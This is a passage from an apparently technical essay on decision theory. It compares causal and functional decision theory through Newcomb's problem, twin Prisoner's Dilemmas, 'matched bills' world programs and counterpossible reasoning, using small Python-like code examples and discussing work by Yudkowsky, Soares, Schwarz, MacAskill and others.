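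### Newcomb's problem with an exact simulation

D is constant in Newcomb's problem too, so the self-model settles quickly. Suppose the predictor runs the agent program exactly and fills the closed box accordingly. An outer-only override gives these scores:

| Simulated choice | Score of one box | Score of two boxes | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Two boxes |
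| Two boxes | $0 | $1,000 | Two boxes |

Taking both boxes scores $1,000 more in each row, so the only fixed point is to take both. Counting fixed points therefore shows no problem here, though it did for both the matched and the mismatched bills. An agent at this fixed point correctly predicts its own choice and its $1,000 payoff, but a program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000.

The depth-limited agent shows where the figure of $1,001,000 comes from. Suppose the agent's program takes one box by default, and both the agent and the predictor run it at depth 1. The simulation at depth 0 takes one box, so the override calculates a payoff of $1,001,000 for taking both, and the agent takes both. But the predictor has run the same program at the same depth, found that it takes both boxes, and left the closed box empty. The agent therefore gets $1,000 instead of $1,001,000.

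If the simulation is exact, no program can receive the $1,001,000 or the $0 in the table, but both amounts occur with a fallible predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares use a predictor that has been right 99% of the time. If it is equally accurate about both choices, one two-boxer in a hundred will receive $1,001,000. Two-boxers still average only $11,000, compared with $990,000 for one-boxers.

Soares and Fallenstein do a similar calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two identical deterministic agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Let p now stand for the probability that the other agent cooperates. An override that changes one agent's action leaves p where it was, which gives:

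```
cooperate:   2·p + 0·(1 − p)  =  2p
defect:      3·p + 1·(1 − p)  =  2p + 1
```

Defecting is better by 1 for every value of p. Both agents reason this way, both defect, and each gets 1 when they could have had 2.

Soares and Fallenstein object to using the same p in both lines because the actions are logically connected, though not causally. Identical deterministic agents in identical situations cannot act differently. If this agent cooperates, p is 1 and it gets 2, and if it defects, p is 0 and it gets 1. They add that the copy doesn't have to be perfect. Against an opponent that takes the same action 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

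They also describe a case in which holding the other agent fixed is correct. If someone can change one agent's code after it has been copied but before the agents act, they should make that agent defect. The copy will still run the old code, so the two actions really can differ. Someone who is writing the code that both agents will run should not make it defect.

### The causal decision theorist's defence

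Causal decision theorists generally accept these calculations but deny that they reveal a mistake. In *Causal decision theories*, Yudkowsky describes the theory's method as taking the universe as it will be at the moment of action, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward. This is the physical equivalent of an outer-only override. It determines what the act would cause, given that the predictor has already filled the box.

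Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, gives the usual argument for taking both boxes. The million dollars is either in the box or not, the agent has no influence over which, and in either case it is better off taking both. A causal decision theorist can grant that one-boxing programs end up richer, but reply that the predictor rewarded them for their code and that, given what was in the box, each would have got $1,000 more by taking both.

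The override is clearly right for a change from outside the program, such as a cosmic ray that flips the choice after the predictor has finished. The disagreement is about whether an agent's own choice is also an outside change or a result of the same code that the predictor ran.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats these as two different interventions on one causal model. The model has no arrow from the act to the prediction, because the prediction comes first. It does have an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. Setting the act directly favours two boxes by $1,000. The alternative is to set the decision theory for a whole population, as a policy-maker might do through education, and compare average payoffs. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box prediction when everyone switches from evidential decision theory,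 which judges an act by the outcomes that statistically accompany it and here takes one box, to causal decision theory. The causal theory does better only if

Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001.

If the predictor ignores people's decision theories, Δ is 0 and causal decision theory wins, but if it runs an exact simulation, Δ is 1 and causal decision theory loses by $999,000. A causal model can therefore support either answer, depending on which variable one intervenes on. Most of the argument is about which variable represents the agent's choice.

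In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends causal decision theory but thinks it recommends taking one box when the predictor runs a detailed simulation. Neal recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistics about groups of people. Such a predictor might be right 80% of the time because religion, reading habits or some other shared influence affects how people choose. Taking both boxes is better whatever that influence is. But Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy, such as 99.99%, would require simulating the person's thoughts. If a detailed simulation would be conscious, the person deciding cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation. If they are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box.

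In terms of overrides, such an agent doesn't know which of the two runs its choice will change. Suppose it considers both equally likely, and cares about the real payoff in either case. It should then average two overrides, one that changes only the prediction and one that changes only the final choice:

| Problem | Program's usual output | Usual payoff | Change the prediction only | Change the choice only | Average after a change |
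|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $500,500 |
| Newcomb | One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 | $500,500 |
| Matched bills | 5 | $5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Matched bills | 10 | $10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Mismatched bills | 5 | $0 | $5 | $10 | $7.50 |
| Mismatched bills | 10 | $0 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxing program now gains by changing and a one-boxing program loses, so one-boxing becomes the only fixed point. Neal's argument therefore works for Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't extend to the bills. In matched bills, changing either run alone produces a mismatch, so the agent that takes the $5 still can't gain by changing. In mismatched bills, every program still gains by changing, so there is still no fixed point.

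### Holding the code fixed while changing what it does

Determinism creates a further difficulty for the causal view. *Decision-making under determinism* starts from the idea that an agent should hold fixed whatever it cannot causally control, including what a twin did yesterday and the laws of nature. But under deterministic laws, the past and the laws together settle what the agent will do, so it can't hold both fixed while supposing that it does something else. The same problem arises for a program when we override its output with something its code does not compute, while leaving the code unchanged and assuming that the machine works properly.

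Elga proves that this has a drawback, using two bets that translate easily into programs. Let F be the claim that the machine runs its code faithfully, and let C be the claim that the code returns 10 when a machine runs it faithfully. The agent thinks F is more likely true than false, and it has no influence over whether either claim is true.

In the first bet, the agent wins if it returns 10 and F is true, or if it returns 5 and F is false. It obviously should return 10. In the second bet, it receives a large sum M if C is true, plus a small sum T if it returns 5. This bet has the structure of Newcomb's problem. By the causal argument, the agent should return 5, because doing so adds T whether or not C is true.

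Now consider any decision theory that values an action by supposing that the agent takes it and averaging over the possibilities. If the agent returns 10 and F is true, C must be true. If it returns 5 and F is true, C must be false. This rules out one possibility for each action:

| | F and C | C only | Neither | F only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing 10 | a | b | c | 0 |
| Supposing 5 | 0 | d | e | f |

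The letters are probabilities, and each row adds up to 1. The theory recommends 10 in the first bet only if a > d + e, and 5 in the second only if Md + T > M(a + b). The second condition has to hold however small T is compared with M, so d ≥ a + b. Together these give a > a + b + e, which would make b + e negative, and probabilities can't be negative. So no theory of this kind can recommend both the obvious bet and two-boxing in all such cases.

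Causal decision theorists have several ways to respond. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, propose that when we suppose a different act, we may consider impossible worlds. In such a world, the past and the laws are as they actually are and together determine one act, but the agent does another. The contradiction is kept as small and as local as possible. An outer-only override describes a world of this kind, in which sound hardware runs code that computes 5 but the output is 10. They also propose reading the bet on the laws as a bet about the actual world's laws, so that the proposition being bet on has the same truth value whichever world we consider. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, rejects Elga's assumption that a causal decision theorist has to evaluate both bets by supposing what would happen, and never by treating the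 act as evidence.

### Worlds that react to the override

A small contradiction does no harm if nothing else in the world responds to it. Matched bills does respond, by paying nothing when the two outputs differ. A small addition makes the response worse:

```
def U():
    prediction = A()
    choice = A()
    if choice == prediction:
        return choice
    if choice == 5:
        return 100
    return 0
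```

In every actual run of a deterministic A, the two outputs agree and U returns the agent's choice, so every agent program earns exactly what it would earn in the five-and-ten problem. But the outer-only override gives very different scores. If p is 10, taking the 5 scores 100 and taking the 10 scores 10. If p is 5, taking the 5 scores 5 and taking the 10 scores 0. D(p) is 5 in both cases, so the good fixed point of matched bills no longer exists, and an agent with a correct self-model takes the $5. Offering the $100 costs nothing, because no agent ever collects it.

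A causal decision theorist could reply that the score of 100 is accurate. If a hardware fault turned a 10 into a 5 after the prediction, U would return 100. But the agent uses that score to decide what its code will return, and if the code returns 5, the simulation also returns 5.

Threats can work in the same way as the offer. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who can perfectly predict a wealthy trading agent and has written a computer virus. Once deployed, the virus will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher will deploy it only if the agent is going to pay. An agent that treats the deployment as fixed will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher predicts this and deploys the virus, but would not deploy it against an agent that would refuse to pay.

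U can even detect some overrides without a second run of A. Ibeling and Icard use such a test in one of their proofs. The program tries to change a variable, looks at whether the change took effect, and then restores the old value. For the two bills, the test could be:

```
before = choice
choice = 15 - before
forced = (choice == before)
choice = before
```

Subtracting from 15 turns 5 into 10 and 10 into 5. In a normal run, the second line succeeds and `forced` is false. Under an intervention that fixes `choice`, the program ignores the write, so the value stays the same and `forced` is true. U can then return any payoff for the what-if case. Ibeling and Icard need this freedom for their proof, in which they build a program to satisfy any consistent collection of what-if statements. Someone building an evaluator therefore can't assume that the payoff under an override is related to the payoff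 in a normal run.

The designer can catch this trick by forcing the agent's usual output and checking whether the payoff changes. Ibeling and Icard (2019) turn this check into a requirement. They allow a program to write each variable only once, which already prevents the test above. They call a program functional if fixing variables at the values they would have had anyway does not change the result.

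Matched bills and the version with the $100 offer both meet that requirement. If the agent usually returns 10, forcing it to return 10 gives $10 in both. These programs behave differently only when the forced output differs from the simulated one, which always happens when the evaluator considers an action the agent will not take. Overriding every call would make the two outputs agree again, although a world program that read A's source code could still detect that A computes something else.

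## Making every copy return the chosen value

The outer-only override scores an action using two values, the forced output a and the simulated output p. An all-calls override forces both of them to a, so p drops out and the score is

score(a) = payoff(a, a).

The evaluator no longer needs a self-model, because the original code's output plays no part in the score. It doesn't run that code either, so the deliberation can't restart itself. For the examples so far, the scores are:

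| Problem | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | Return 5: $5 | Return 10: $10 |
| Matched bills | Return 5: $5 | Return 10: $10 |
| Matched bills with the $100 offer | Return 5: $5 | Return 10: $10 |
| Mismatched bills | Return 5: $0 | Return 10: $0 |
| Newcomb, exact simulation | One box: $1,000,000 | Two boxes: $1,000 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | Cooperate: 2 | Defect: 1 |

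Each score is what a program hard-coded to take that action would earn. The $100 offer has no effect, because it applies only when the two outputs differ.

The zeros for mismatched bills are correct, but they leave the agent with a tie, which a small cost on one side is enough to break. In the version of Death in Damascus that Yudkowsky and Soares use, fleeing to Aleppo costs the equivalent of $1,000. Death will be waiting in either city, so they conclude that the man should stay and save the expense. They would also have him pay $1 for a truly random coin, which gives him an even chance of escaping. To assess such a coin in mismatched bills, the evaluator has to force a probability instead of a value. If each run independently returns 10 with probability q, the expected payoff is 15q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of $3.75 at q = 1/2.

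Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar game in which a player loses if it makes the same choice as a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows their theory. Fiona always loses, while other agents might win. They consider this unfair to her and would compare her result with that of another agent playing against its own copy. Mismatched bills is already fair in this sense because it runs a copy of whichever agent is playing. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for turning an unfair game into its fair counterpart.

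### The formula of functional decision theory

Functional decision theory uses the all-calls override as a general rule for choosing. The agent asks which output of its decision function would be best if everything running the function produced it. Levinstein and Soares (2020) write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that all instances of the function "counterfactually co-vary".

The formula is easiest to read next to the one for causal decision theory:

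```
CDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximises  E( V | do(Act = a), Obs = x )

FDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximises  E( V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a) )
```

P is the agent's probability distribution over the variables in its model of the world, G is a graph showing which variables depend on which, and x is what the agent has observed. V is the value of the outcome, and E(V | ...) is the expected value of V under the stated condition. The operator `do` sets one variable, recomputes everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the other variables unchanged.

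Functional decision theory applies `do` to a variable that stands for the output of the formula itself, whereas causal decision theory applies it to Act, the agent's physical action. The paper underlines the formula to show that it is the name of a variable in the model, and that the agent doesn't have to calculate its value first.

Causal decision theory updates its probabilities on the observation x, whereas in functional decision theory x is part of the variable's name, so an agent that observes something different sets a different variable.

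Yudkowsky and Soares first write the formula with another operator, `true`, in place of `do`. It would take any logical sentence and revise P to describe a world in which that sentence is true:

```
FDT*(P, x) = the a that maximises  E( V | true("FDT(P, x)" = a) )
```

This version needs no graph, but they concede that nobody knows how to define `true`. So they require someone to supply a graph of both the logical and causal dependencies, and reuse `do`. For matched bills, the graph has arrows from the variable for A's output to both `prediction` and `choice`, and from those two to the payoff.

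The supplied graph also determines which correlations an action preserves. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from the agent's decision function to smoking but none to cancer, so their agent smokes. In Newcomb's problem, they draw an arrow from the decision function to the prediction, so the agent takes one box. Without that arrow, an agent using the same formula would take both boxes.

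They also answer the objection that Fiona should take both boxes because she is almost certain that she will take one box, and therefore that the closed box is full. They reply that her estimate of what is in the box depends on her function returning "one box". When she considers taking both, she has to change the function's output in the graph, and the box is then probably empty.

Yudkowsky (2009) presents an earlier version of the theory in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* and argues for including a variable of this kind. Suppose a factory builds two calculators, sets both to compute 123 × 456, and sends one to Mars and one to Venus. An observer who has inspected both completely, but hasn't done the multiplication, knows that the displays will match without knowing what they will show. If the observer then sees 56,088 on Venus, they can infer what the calculator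 on Mars will display. Under the standard rules for causal graphs, two effects are independent once we know everything about their common causes. The observer already knows the calculators' shared physical history, so that history can't account for the remaining correlation. The graph therefore needs another common cause, the unknown result of the multiplication.

This is a good argument for including the extra variable in a model of one's beliefs, but a weaker one for intervening on that variable, since nobody thinks they can choose the value of 123 × 456. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theory has the same difficulty. A deterministic agent can take only one action, just as its function can have only one output. If imagining other actions is a legitimate way to choose, imagining other outputs should be too.

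### One compilation or every compilation

A third place to intervene lies between the final action and the abstract function. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) add a variable for the agent's policy, the rule that produces its decision. When a twin has the same source code, they write, intervening on this policy could mean changing the result of compiling the code on this one occasion, which leaves the twin as it was, or changing how the code compiles on every occasion, which changes the twin as well. They call the first notion of causality physical and the second logical.

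Two versions of matched bills show the difference:

```
def U_shared():
    policy = compile(source)
    prediction = policy()
    choice = policy()
    return choice if choice == prediction else 0

def U_separate():
    prediction = compile(source)()
    choice = compile(source)()
    return choice if choice == prediction else 0
```

Both versions pay every deterministic agent the same amount. For an agent whose code returns 5, the value of returning 10 depends on the override:

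| What the override changes | One shared compilation | Two separate compilations |
|---|---|---|
| The final call only | $0 | $0 |
| The compilation that makes the choice | $10 | $0 |
| Every compilation | $10 | $10 |

The middle row corresponds to what MacDermott and colleagues call updateless causal decision theory. An agent using this theory chooses a policy instead of an action, but keeps the physical notion of causality. In their models, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where the prediction depends on its policy, but still defects against a twin, whose policy comes from a separate compilation. To make an agent cooperate with its copy, the override also has to apply to the copy's policy.

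The source code doesn't determine which row to use. Whoever builds the evaluator has to decide what counts as changing the agent, and that decision is part of the model.

The builder of a small program can make any of these changes and see what happens, but an agent in the world would have to discover the effects for itself. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment for physical interventions on actions, in which the experimenter finds similar agents facing the same problem, assigns them actions at random, and records the results. The experimenter has to act from outside the system so that no predictor can foresee the assignment. MacDermott and colleagues know of no corresponding experiment for logical interventions, and conclude that we can't yet say how an agent could learn, even in principle, what functional decision theory requires it to know.

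They also separate how far the override reaches from how observations are treated, which affects one of the best-known objections to the theory. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only because the simulation took the right one. A note explains this, and the predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. According to functional decision theory, the agent should take the left box, because if its function returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "left" too, and there would be no bomb.

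MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb, and that an agent certain of each action's outcome should take the better action. But this case doesn't count against the all-calls override by itself. MacDermott and colleagues describe a variant that intervenes on the logical variable and also updates on observations. An agent using this variant cooperates with a twin but takes both boxes when it can see that both are full. By the same reasoning, it should pay the $100 here. A designer could therefore change every copy's output without ignoring what the agent has seen.

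### Which computations count as copies

To force every call, the evaluator has to find every run of the agent program, and searching U for the name `A` isn't enough. If a predictor runs a rewritten version of A, or works out A's output from its source code without running it, `prediction` stays at 5 when the evaluator forces 10, so the all-calls override changes only the outer call.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm if an opponent's version were in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscured. If every program that computes the same function counted as a copy, far too much would be included for an agent that takes no input. This agent's function is just the value 5, so every other part of U that returns 5 would count. For example, if U had a separate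 subroutine that returned the day of the month, the override would change that subroutine's output on the fifth.

Nor can the evaluator freely rewrite U into an equivalent form that makes the calls easier to find. For an agent that returns 5, these two programs provably return the same result:

```
def U():
    return 5

def U_rewritten():
    return 5 + 19 * (A() - 5)
```

The first program does not depend on the agent. In the second, forcing A to return 10 gives 5 + 19 × 5 = 100, and replacing 19 with another number can give any score. The rewriting is valid only because A returns 5, and the override changes what A returns. A usable rule would have to allow rewriting that exposes a hidden copy but prohibit rewriting that adds a dependence on A where there was none.

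MacAskill doubts that there is an objective fact about which algorithm a physical process runs, because he thinks it depends on how we interpret the output. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, but if the sign means "positive" in that country, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. If we interpret outputs loosely enough to find every copy of an algorithm, we might also find one somewhere irrelevant, such as in the US economy.

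This objection is less serious for U, where the comparison `choice == prediction` determines how to read the program's outputs, than for an agent that has to find computations in a physical world, which has no such line of code. Even in U, someone has to decide whether a predictor that returns "not 10" to represent 5 contains a copy of A.

Partial copies need a further rule. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. They would model it with one arrow from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness. With the earlier payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives:

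```
cooperate:   0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0  =  1.6
defect:      0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3  =  1.4
```

Cooperating is better whenever the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time. If the prediction in matched bills were equally unreliable, returning 10 would score $8 and returning 5 would score $4. In mismatched bills the scores would be $2 and $1, so there would no longer be a tie.

These calculations assume that we know how the opponent's output depends on the agent's. Soares and Fallenstein point out that some algorithms correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and that others use an imperfect model of it. They have no account of how a change to one algorithm should affect these others. The 80% could describe either a copy with random errors or an unrelated program that usually gives the same answer. Forcing A's output should change the copy's output but not the unrelated program's.

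MacAskill uses this to object to how the theory treats Newcomb's problem. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm, so functional decision theory should treat the correlation as merely statistical and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most possible predictors are like this, which would mean the theory usually rejects one-boxing, the answer that motivated it. Its defenders could accept two-boxing in such cases, as MacAskill reports Abram Demski suggesting. But if predictors were made gradually more sophisticated, a tiny change would still at some point switch the recommendation from two boxes to one.

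The override can also extend to people who merely follow the same theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes someone deciding whether to have a child, which would make the parent's life miserable. They have reason to think that their own father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they prefer a miserable life to none. The theory therefore recommends having the child, although the person already exists and would be happier without one.

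A reader of Schwarz's post replied that if father and child are certain to choose alike, the example requires an endless line of miserable ancestors and can't arise. Schwarz answered that he never meant the correlation to be perfect. With an imperfect correlation the example is consistent, but it depends entirely on counting the father's decision as a run of the child's function. A narrower definition of a copy would avoid the result, but it might also exclude predictors that the theory must include.

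A 2026 blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, describes a case in which whether you are someone's copy depends on what you choose. Suppose you enter a Prisoner's Dilemma with someone who was psychologically identical to you until then, and they defect. If you defect too, you appear to be running the same algorithm, so you should have cooperated. If you cooperate, you are running different algorithms, so you should have defected. For programs, this paradox disappears if the evaluator identifies the copies from the original code before it overrides any output. This solution assumes that both programs' code is available and that there is a definite answer to whether it matches.

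### The deliberation before the output

An agent usually does some work before it returns an answer, and an override has to do something with that work. This matters if the world can see it. Suppose an agent records its plan in a log, and U pays only if the log agrees with the choice:

```
def A():
    plan = max(5, 10)
    write_log(plan)
    return plan

def U():
    choice = A()
    if read_log() == choice:
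        return choice
    return 0
```

The agent plans to take the $10, writes this down, and gets $10. There are at least three ways to force its output:

| Method | Forced to return 10 | Forced to return 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip A's code and return the value | $0 | $0 |
| Run A's code, then replace what it returns | $10 | $0 |
| Replace the value of `plan` | $10 | $5 |

The first method leaves the log empty. It fails the basic check on an evaluator because forcing the usual output changes the payoff. The second passes that check, but when it forces 5, the log still contains a plan to take the $10. The deliberation doesn't match the output, just as the simulation didn't match the final choice under the outer-only override. The third method gives the same result as a program that really plans to take the $5.

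Replacing `plan` works here because the replacement happens before A writes the log entry. If A also logged the two numbers it was comparing, the log would show A comparing 5 with 10 and then planning to take the smaller. Moving the override earlier would change the agent's reasons as well as its decision.

If the evaluator works backwards and revises the deliberation to fit the forced output, it can reach false conclusions about what the actions are worth. The 2009 exchange began with an example of this from Gary Drescher, who had proposed a "metacircular" decision theory in which an agent also chooses which facts to hold fixed. An agent has actions A1 to An, and action Ai is worth i. It works out that A7 is worth 7 and then considers A6. It knows that it always picks the best action, so it concludes that if it picked A6, A6 would have to be worth at least 7, although A6 is worth only 6.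 Similarly, an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill would reason that if it took the $5 bill, that bill would have to be worth at least $10.

Yudkowsky's answer was to cut the output off from everything that logically produces it. The evaluator fixes the starting state of the computation, sets the output, and recalculates only what follows from the output, without inferring anything about why the agent chose as it did. A counterfactual about Lee Harvey Oswald works the same way. If we ask what would have happened had Oswald not shot Kennedy, the usual answer is that nobody would have, even though learning that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy would lead us to infer that someone else did. Yudkowsky suggested that cutting off the output may also be necessary to stop the regress that occurs when a formula has to model its own output.

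Drescher agreed that the cut avoids the mistake, and said that the example was meant only to show that any what-if needs a rule for what to hold fixed. Dai thought that no causal graph was necessary. Dai's evaluator would replace the call to the agent with "return A6", run the world program, and calculate a value of 6. This procedure doesn't involve reasoning about why the agent returned A6, so it can't produce the bad inference.

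Dai later gave a reason for keeping part of the inference. If a similar agent is about to make the same decision, the evaluator should predict that it will choose A6 too, and it can predict this by assuming that A6 has the higher value. After making the prediction, Dai's evaluator would drop that assumption and calculate the value of the outcome separately. Another commenter proposed a similar separation between a simulated agent's beliefs and the real agent's. Yudkowsky replied that this would need exact rules for which inferences may pass between the two, and that causal graphs already provide such rules.

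For U as written above, Dai's substitution never runs A's code and so leaves the log empty, while Yudkowsky's cut leaves the original plan of 10 in it. Both give $0 for returning 5. They solve Drescher's problem by ignoring the deliberation, so they can give the wrong answer when the world responds to that deliberation. Yudkowsky raised a physical version of this difficulty in the same exchange. A computer's transistors exert a slight gravitational pull on everything around them while it is still calculating, so the agent can't simulate the rest of the universe exactly without knowing the details of its own unfinished calculation. Backward inference can also enter through formal proofs about the agent's code, where no step explicitly revises the deliberation.

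### Two overrides of the same call

World programs can contain what-if questions of their own. Suppose that U includes a referee, who works out what the agent would have received for returning 10 and fines it for any shortfall:

```
def U():
    choice = A()
    with A forced to return 10:
        target = A()
    return choice - (target - choice)
```

An agent that always returns 5 has a shortfall of 5, so it ends up with nothing. Suppose the evaluator computes the value of returning 5 by forcing every call to A to return 5. The call that sets `target` is then subject to two overrides, the evaluator's 5 and the referee's 10. If the referee's inner override takes precedence, `target` is 10 and the payoff is $0, which is correct. If the evaluator's outer override takes precedence, `target` is 5, there is no fine, and the payoff is $5.

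Software tests also usually let the inner override take precedence, and this is necessary whenever one agent models another that is considering alternatives. If the outer override took precedence, a simulated rival that asked "What if A returned 5?" and "What if A returned 10?" would get the same answer to both.

In another program, the same rule appears to fail. Here U keeps a record of an earlier run of A and uses it to make the prediction in matched bills:

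```
saved = A()

def U():
    with A forced to return saved:
        prediction = A()
    choice = A()
    return choice if choice == prediction else 0
```

For an agent that returns 5, `saved` is 5. If the evaluator then forces A to return 10 throughout U and the inner override takes precedence, the prediction is 5, the choice is 10, and the payoff is $0. If the outer override takes precedence, the prediction and the choice are both 10 and the payoff is $10. This time, the second payoff is what a program that always returned 10 would earn.

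The problem is that `saved` holds an output that A produced before the override began. If the evaluator also forces that earlier run, `saved` becomes 10 and the inner override gives the right answer. So the inner override can work in both programs, provided the evaluator changes every stored value that came from A. But if U's programmer had typed `saved = 5`, the evaluator should leave it alone. Both versions have 5 in memory when U starts, so the evaluator has to determine where the number came from.

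When an inner override ends, the override outside it must take effect again. In the second program, the call that sets `choice` comes after the inner block. If leaving that block restored A's original code instead of the evaluator's override, `choice` would be 5 even though the evaluator was testing 10. The evaluator therefore needs to keep its overrides in a stack, with the most recent on top, and remove only the top one when a block ends.

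### Supposing something impossible

Running an edited program involves no contradiction. Replacing both calls in matched bills with the number 10 produces an ordinary program that returns 10. The philosophical difficulty is in claiming that this result is what would have happened if the original function had returned 10. The function is a mathematical object, so if it returns 5, it could not have returned 10, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been anything other than 7336. A conditional whose "if" clause is impossible in this way is called a *counterpossible*.

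Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, objects that we have no good models of how to suppose an impossible proposition. In a mathematical proof by contradiction, we accept whatever follows from the supposition, including absurdities. By that standard, if the theory recommended two boxes, the closed box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

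One reply is that people already reason selectively about impossibilities. Soares and Fallenstein note that we can imagine how the internet's cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. This reasoning would still seem right after a proof that P and NP differ. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their agent only has to handle narrow impossible suppositions about how a prediction would change if its own function had a different output. They treat the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. People can evidently reason this way in practice, but the examples don't give an evaluator a rule to follow.

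Schwarz also doubts that the revised probabilities would still obey the laws of probability. An agent that supposes its function returns 10 presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which, together with the function's definition, entails that the function returns 5. The agent would therefore be certain of some premises while rejecting what follows from them, which no probability distribution permits. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an existing theorem, which derives expected-utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences, also covers their theory, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes the agent's probabilities obey the laws of probability.

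A third criticism is that it is unclear whether changing the function's output for one input should leave its outputs for all other inputs the same. Suppose matched bills sets `prediction` by calling A(0) and `choice` by calling A(1). For an agent that normally returns 5, forcing only A(1) to return 10 gives $0, while forcing both calls to return 10 gives $10. The formula has a separate variable for each input, so a supplied graph can represent either answer, but it doesn't determine which one is right.

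Schwarz asks why the theory needs an impossible supposition when the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that returns 10. Such agents exist, so this supposition is possible. Kocurek develops the point in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* by distinguishing two readings of "if my decision algorithm returned 10". If "my decision algorithm" refers to the function the agent actually uses, the supposition is impossible. But the phrase can also refer to whatever algorithm the agent would be using in the imagined situation, in which case the agent is only supposing that it has a different algorithm.

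Kocurek argues that the second reading is enough to get the theory's answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus, and that it suits people better, since few of us know what algorithm we use. The first reading is relevant only to an agent that is certain it would still be using the same function if the output were different. An artificial agent with access to its own source code might be in that position, so an agent that uses a quine to hold its exact code in memory is the most likely to face the impossible version.

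Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a proposal like the second reading, in which the agent imagines using some other function f in place of its actual function d. They rejected it because the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts d. To keep the prediction in line with the action, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as though d behaved like f, which brings back the original question. Imagining a different program removes the contradiction but doesn't identify the copies. In matched bills, for example, if a program that returns 10 replaces A only in the last call, the payoff is $0, and if it replaces A in both calls, the payoff is $10.

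The same is true of a formulation that makes no mention of impossible worlds and treats the choice as a search over programs. It writes U as a function that takes an agent program as input, runs U on each candidate, and picks the candidate with the highest payoff:

```
def U(policy):
    prediction = policy()
    choice = policy()
    return choice if choice == prediction else 0
```

This gives $5 for a program that returns 5 and $10 for one that returns 10, without a special operator or a supplied graph. But whoever wrote `policy()` in both lines had already specified the dependence that a graph would show. If the first line called a stored copy of the original agent, the search would give a different answer.

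For agents that do need counterpossibles, Kocurek offers a reply to Schwarz's worry about probability. The laws of probability use words such as "not" and "and", which can mean one thing to the theorist and another to the agent. An agent that supposes something contradictory can be reinterpreting its own terms while its probabilities still obey the laws as the theorist understands them. On this approach, an agent that supposes A returns 10 is considering a different interpretation of "A" under which the sentence is true, so no function has to return a value other than its own.

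Kocurek acknowledges that this theory is incomplete, because there are many possible reinterpretations and only some are reasonable in a given context. For matched bills, one reinterpretation lets "A" refer to a program that returns 10 in both lines of U, and another does so only in the second line. Both are consistent, but the first gives $10 and the second gives $0.

An agent can also avoid counterpossibles by using ordinary conditional probabilities, asking what it should expect given that its policy returns 10. MacDermott and colleagues think this approach, called updateless evidential decision theory, is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. It needs only observed correlations, and the two theories seem to differ only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* counts this similarity as a failure,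 because a theory that treats every correlation with the agent's algorithm as relevant no longer distinguishes a predictor from a gene. The earlier problem of division by zero also remains if the agent is certain it returns 5.

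## How an agent proves that the ten dollars are worth nothing

An agent can evaluate its options by reasoning about its own code and the world's code in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic (PA), without running an edited program. To find the value of taking the $10 bill, it assumes A() = 10 and tries to prove what U() equals.

This approach seems to solve the problem of finding copies. If a predictor contains a disguised version of A, and PA can prove that the two always give the same output, a search through all proofs will eventually use that fact. Soares and Fallenstein count this as a bonus, because nobody has to tell the agent where it is in the world.

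### An override as an added assumption

Take matched bills and the agent whose code returns 5. To ask about the $10 bill, we reason from these premises:

```
from A's code:       A() = 5
from U's code:       prediction = A()   and   choice = A()
added assumption:    A() = 10
```

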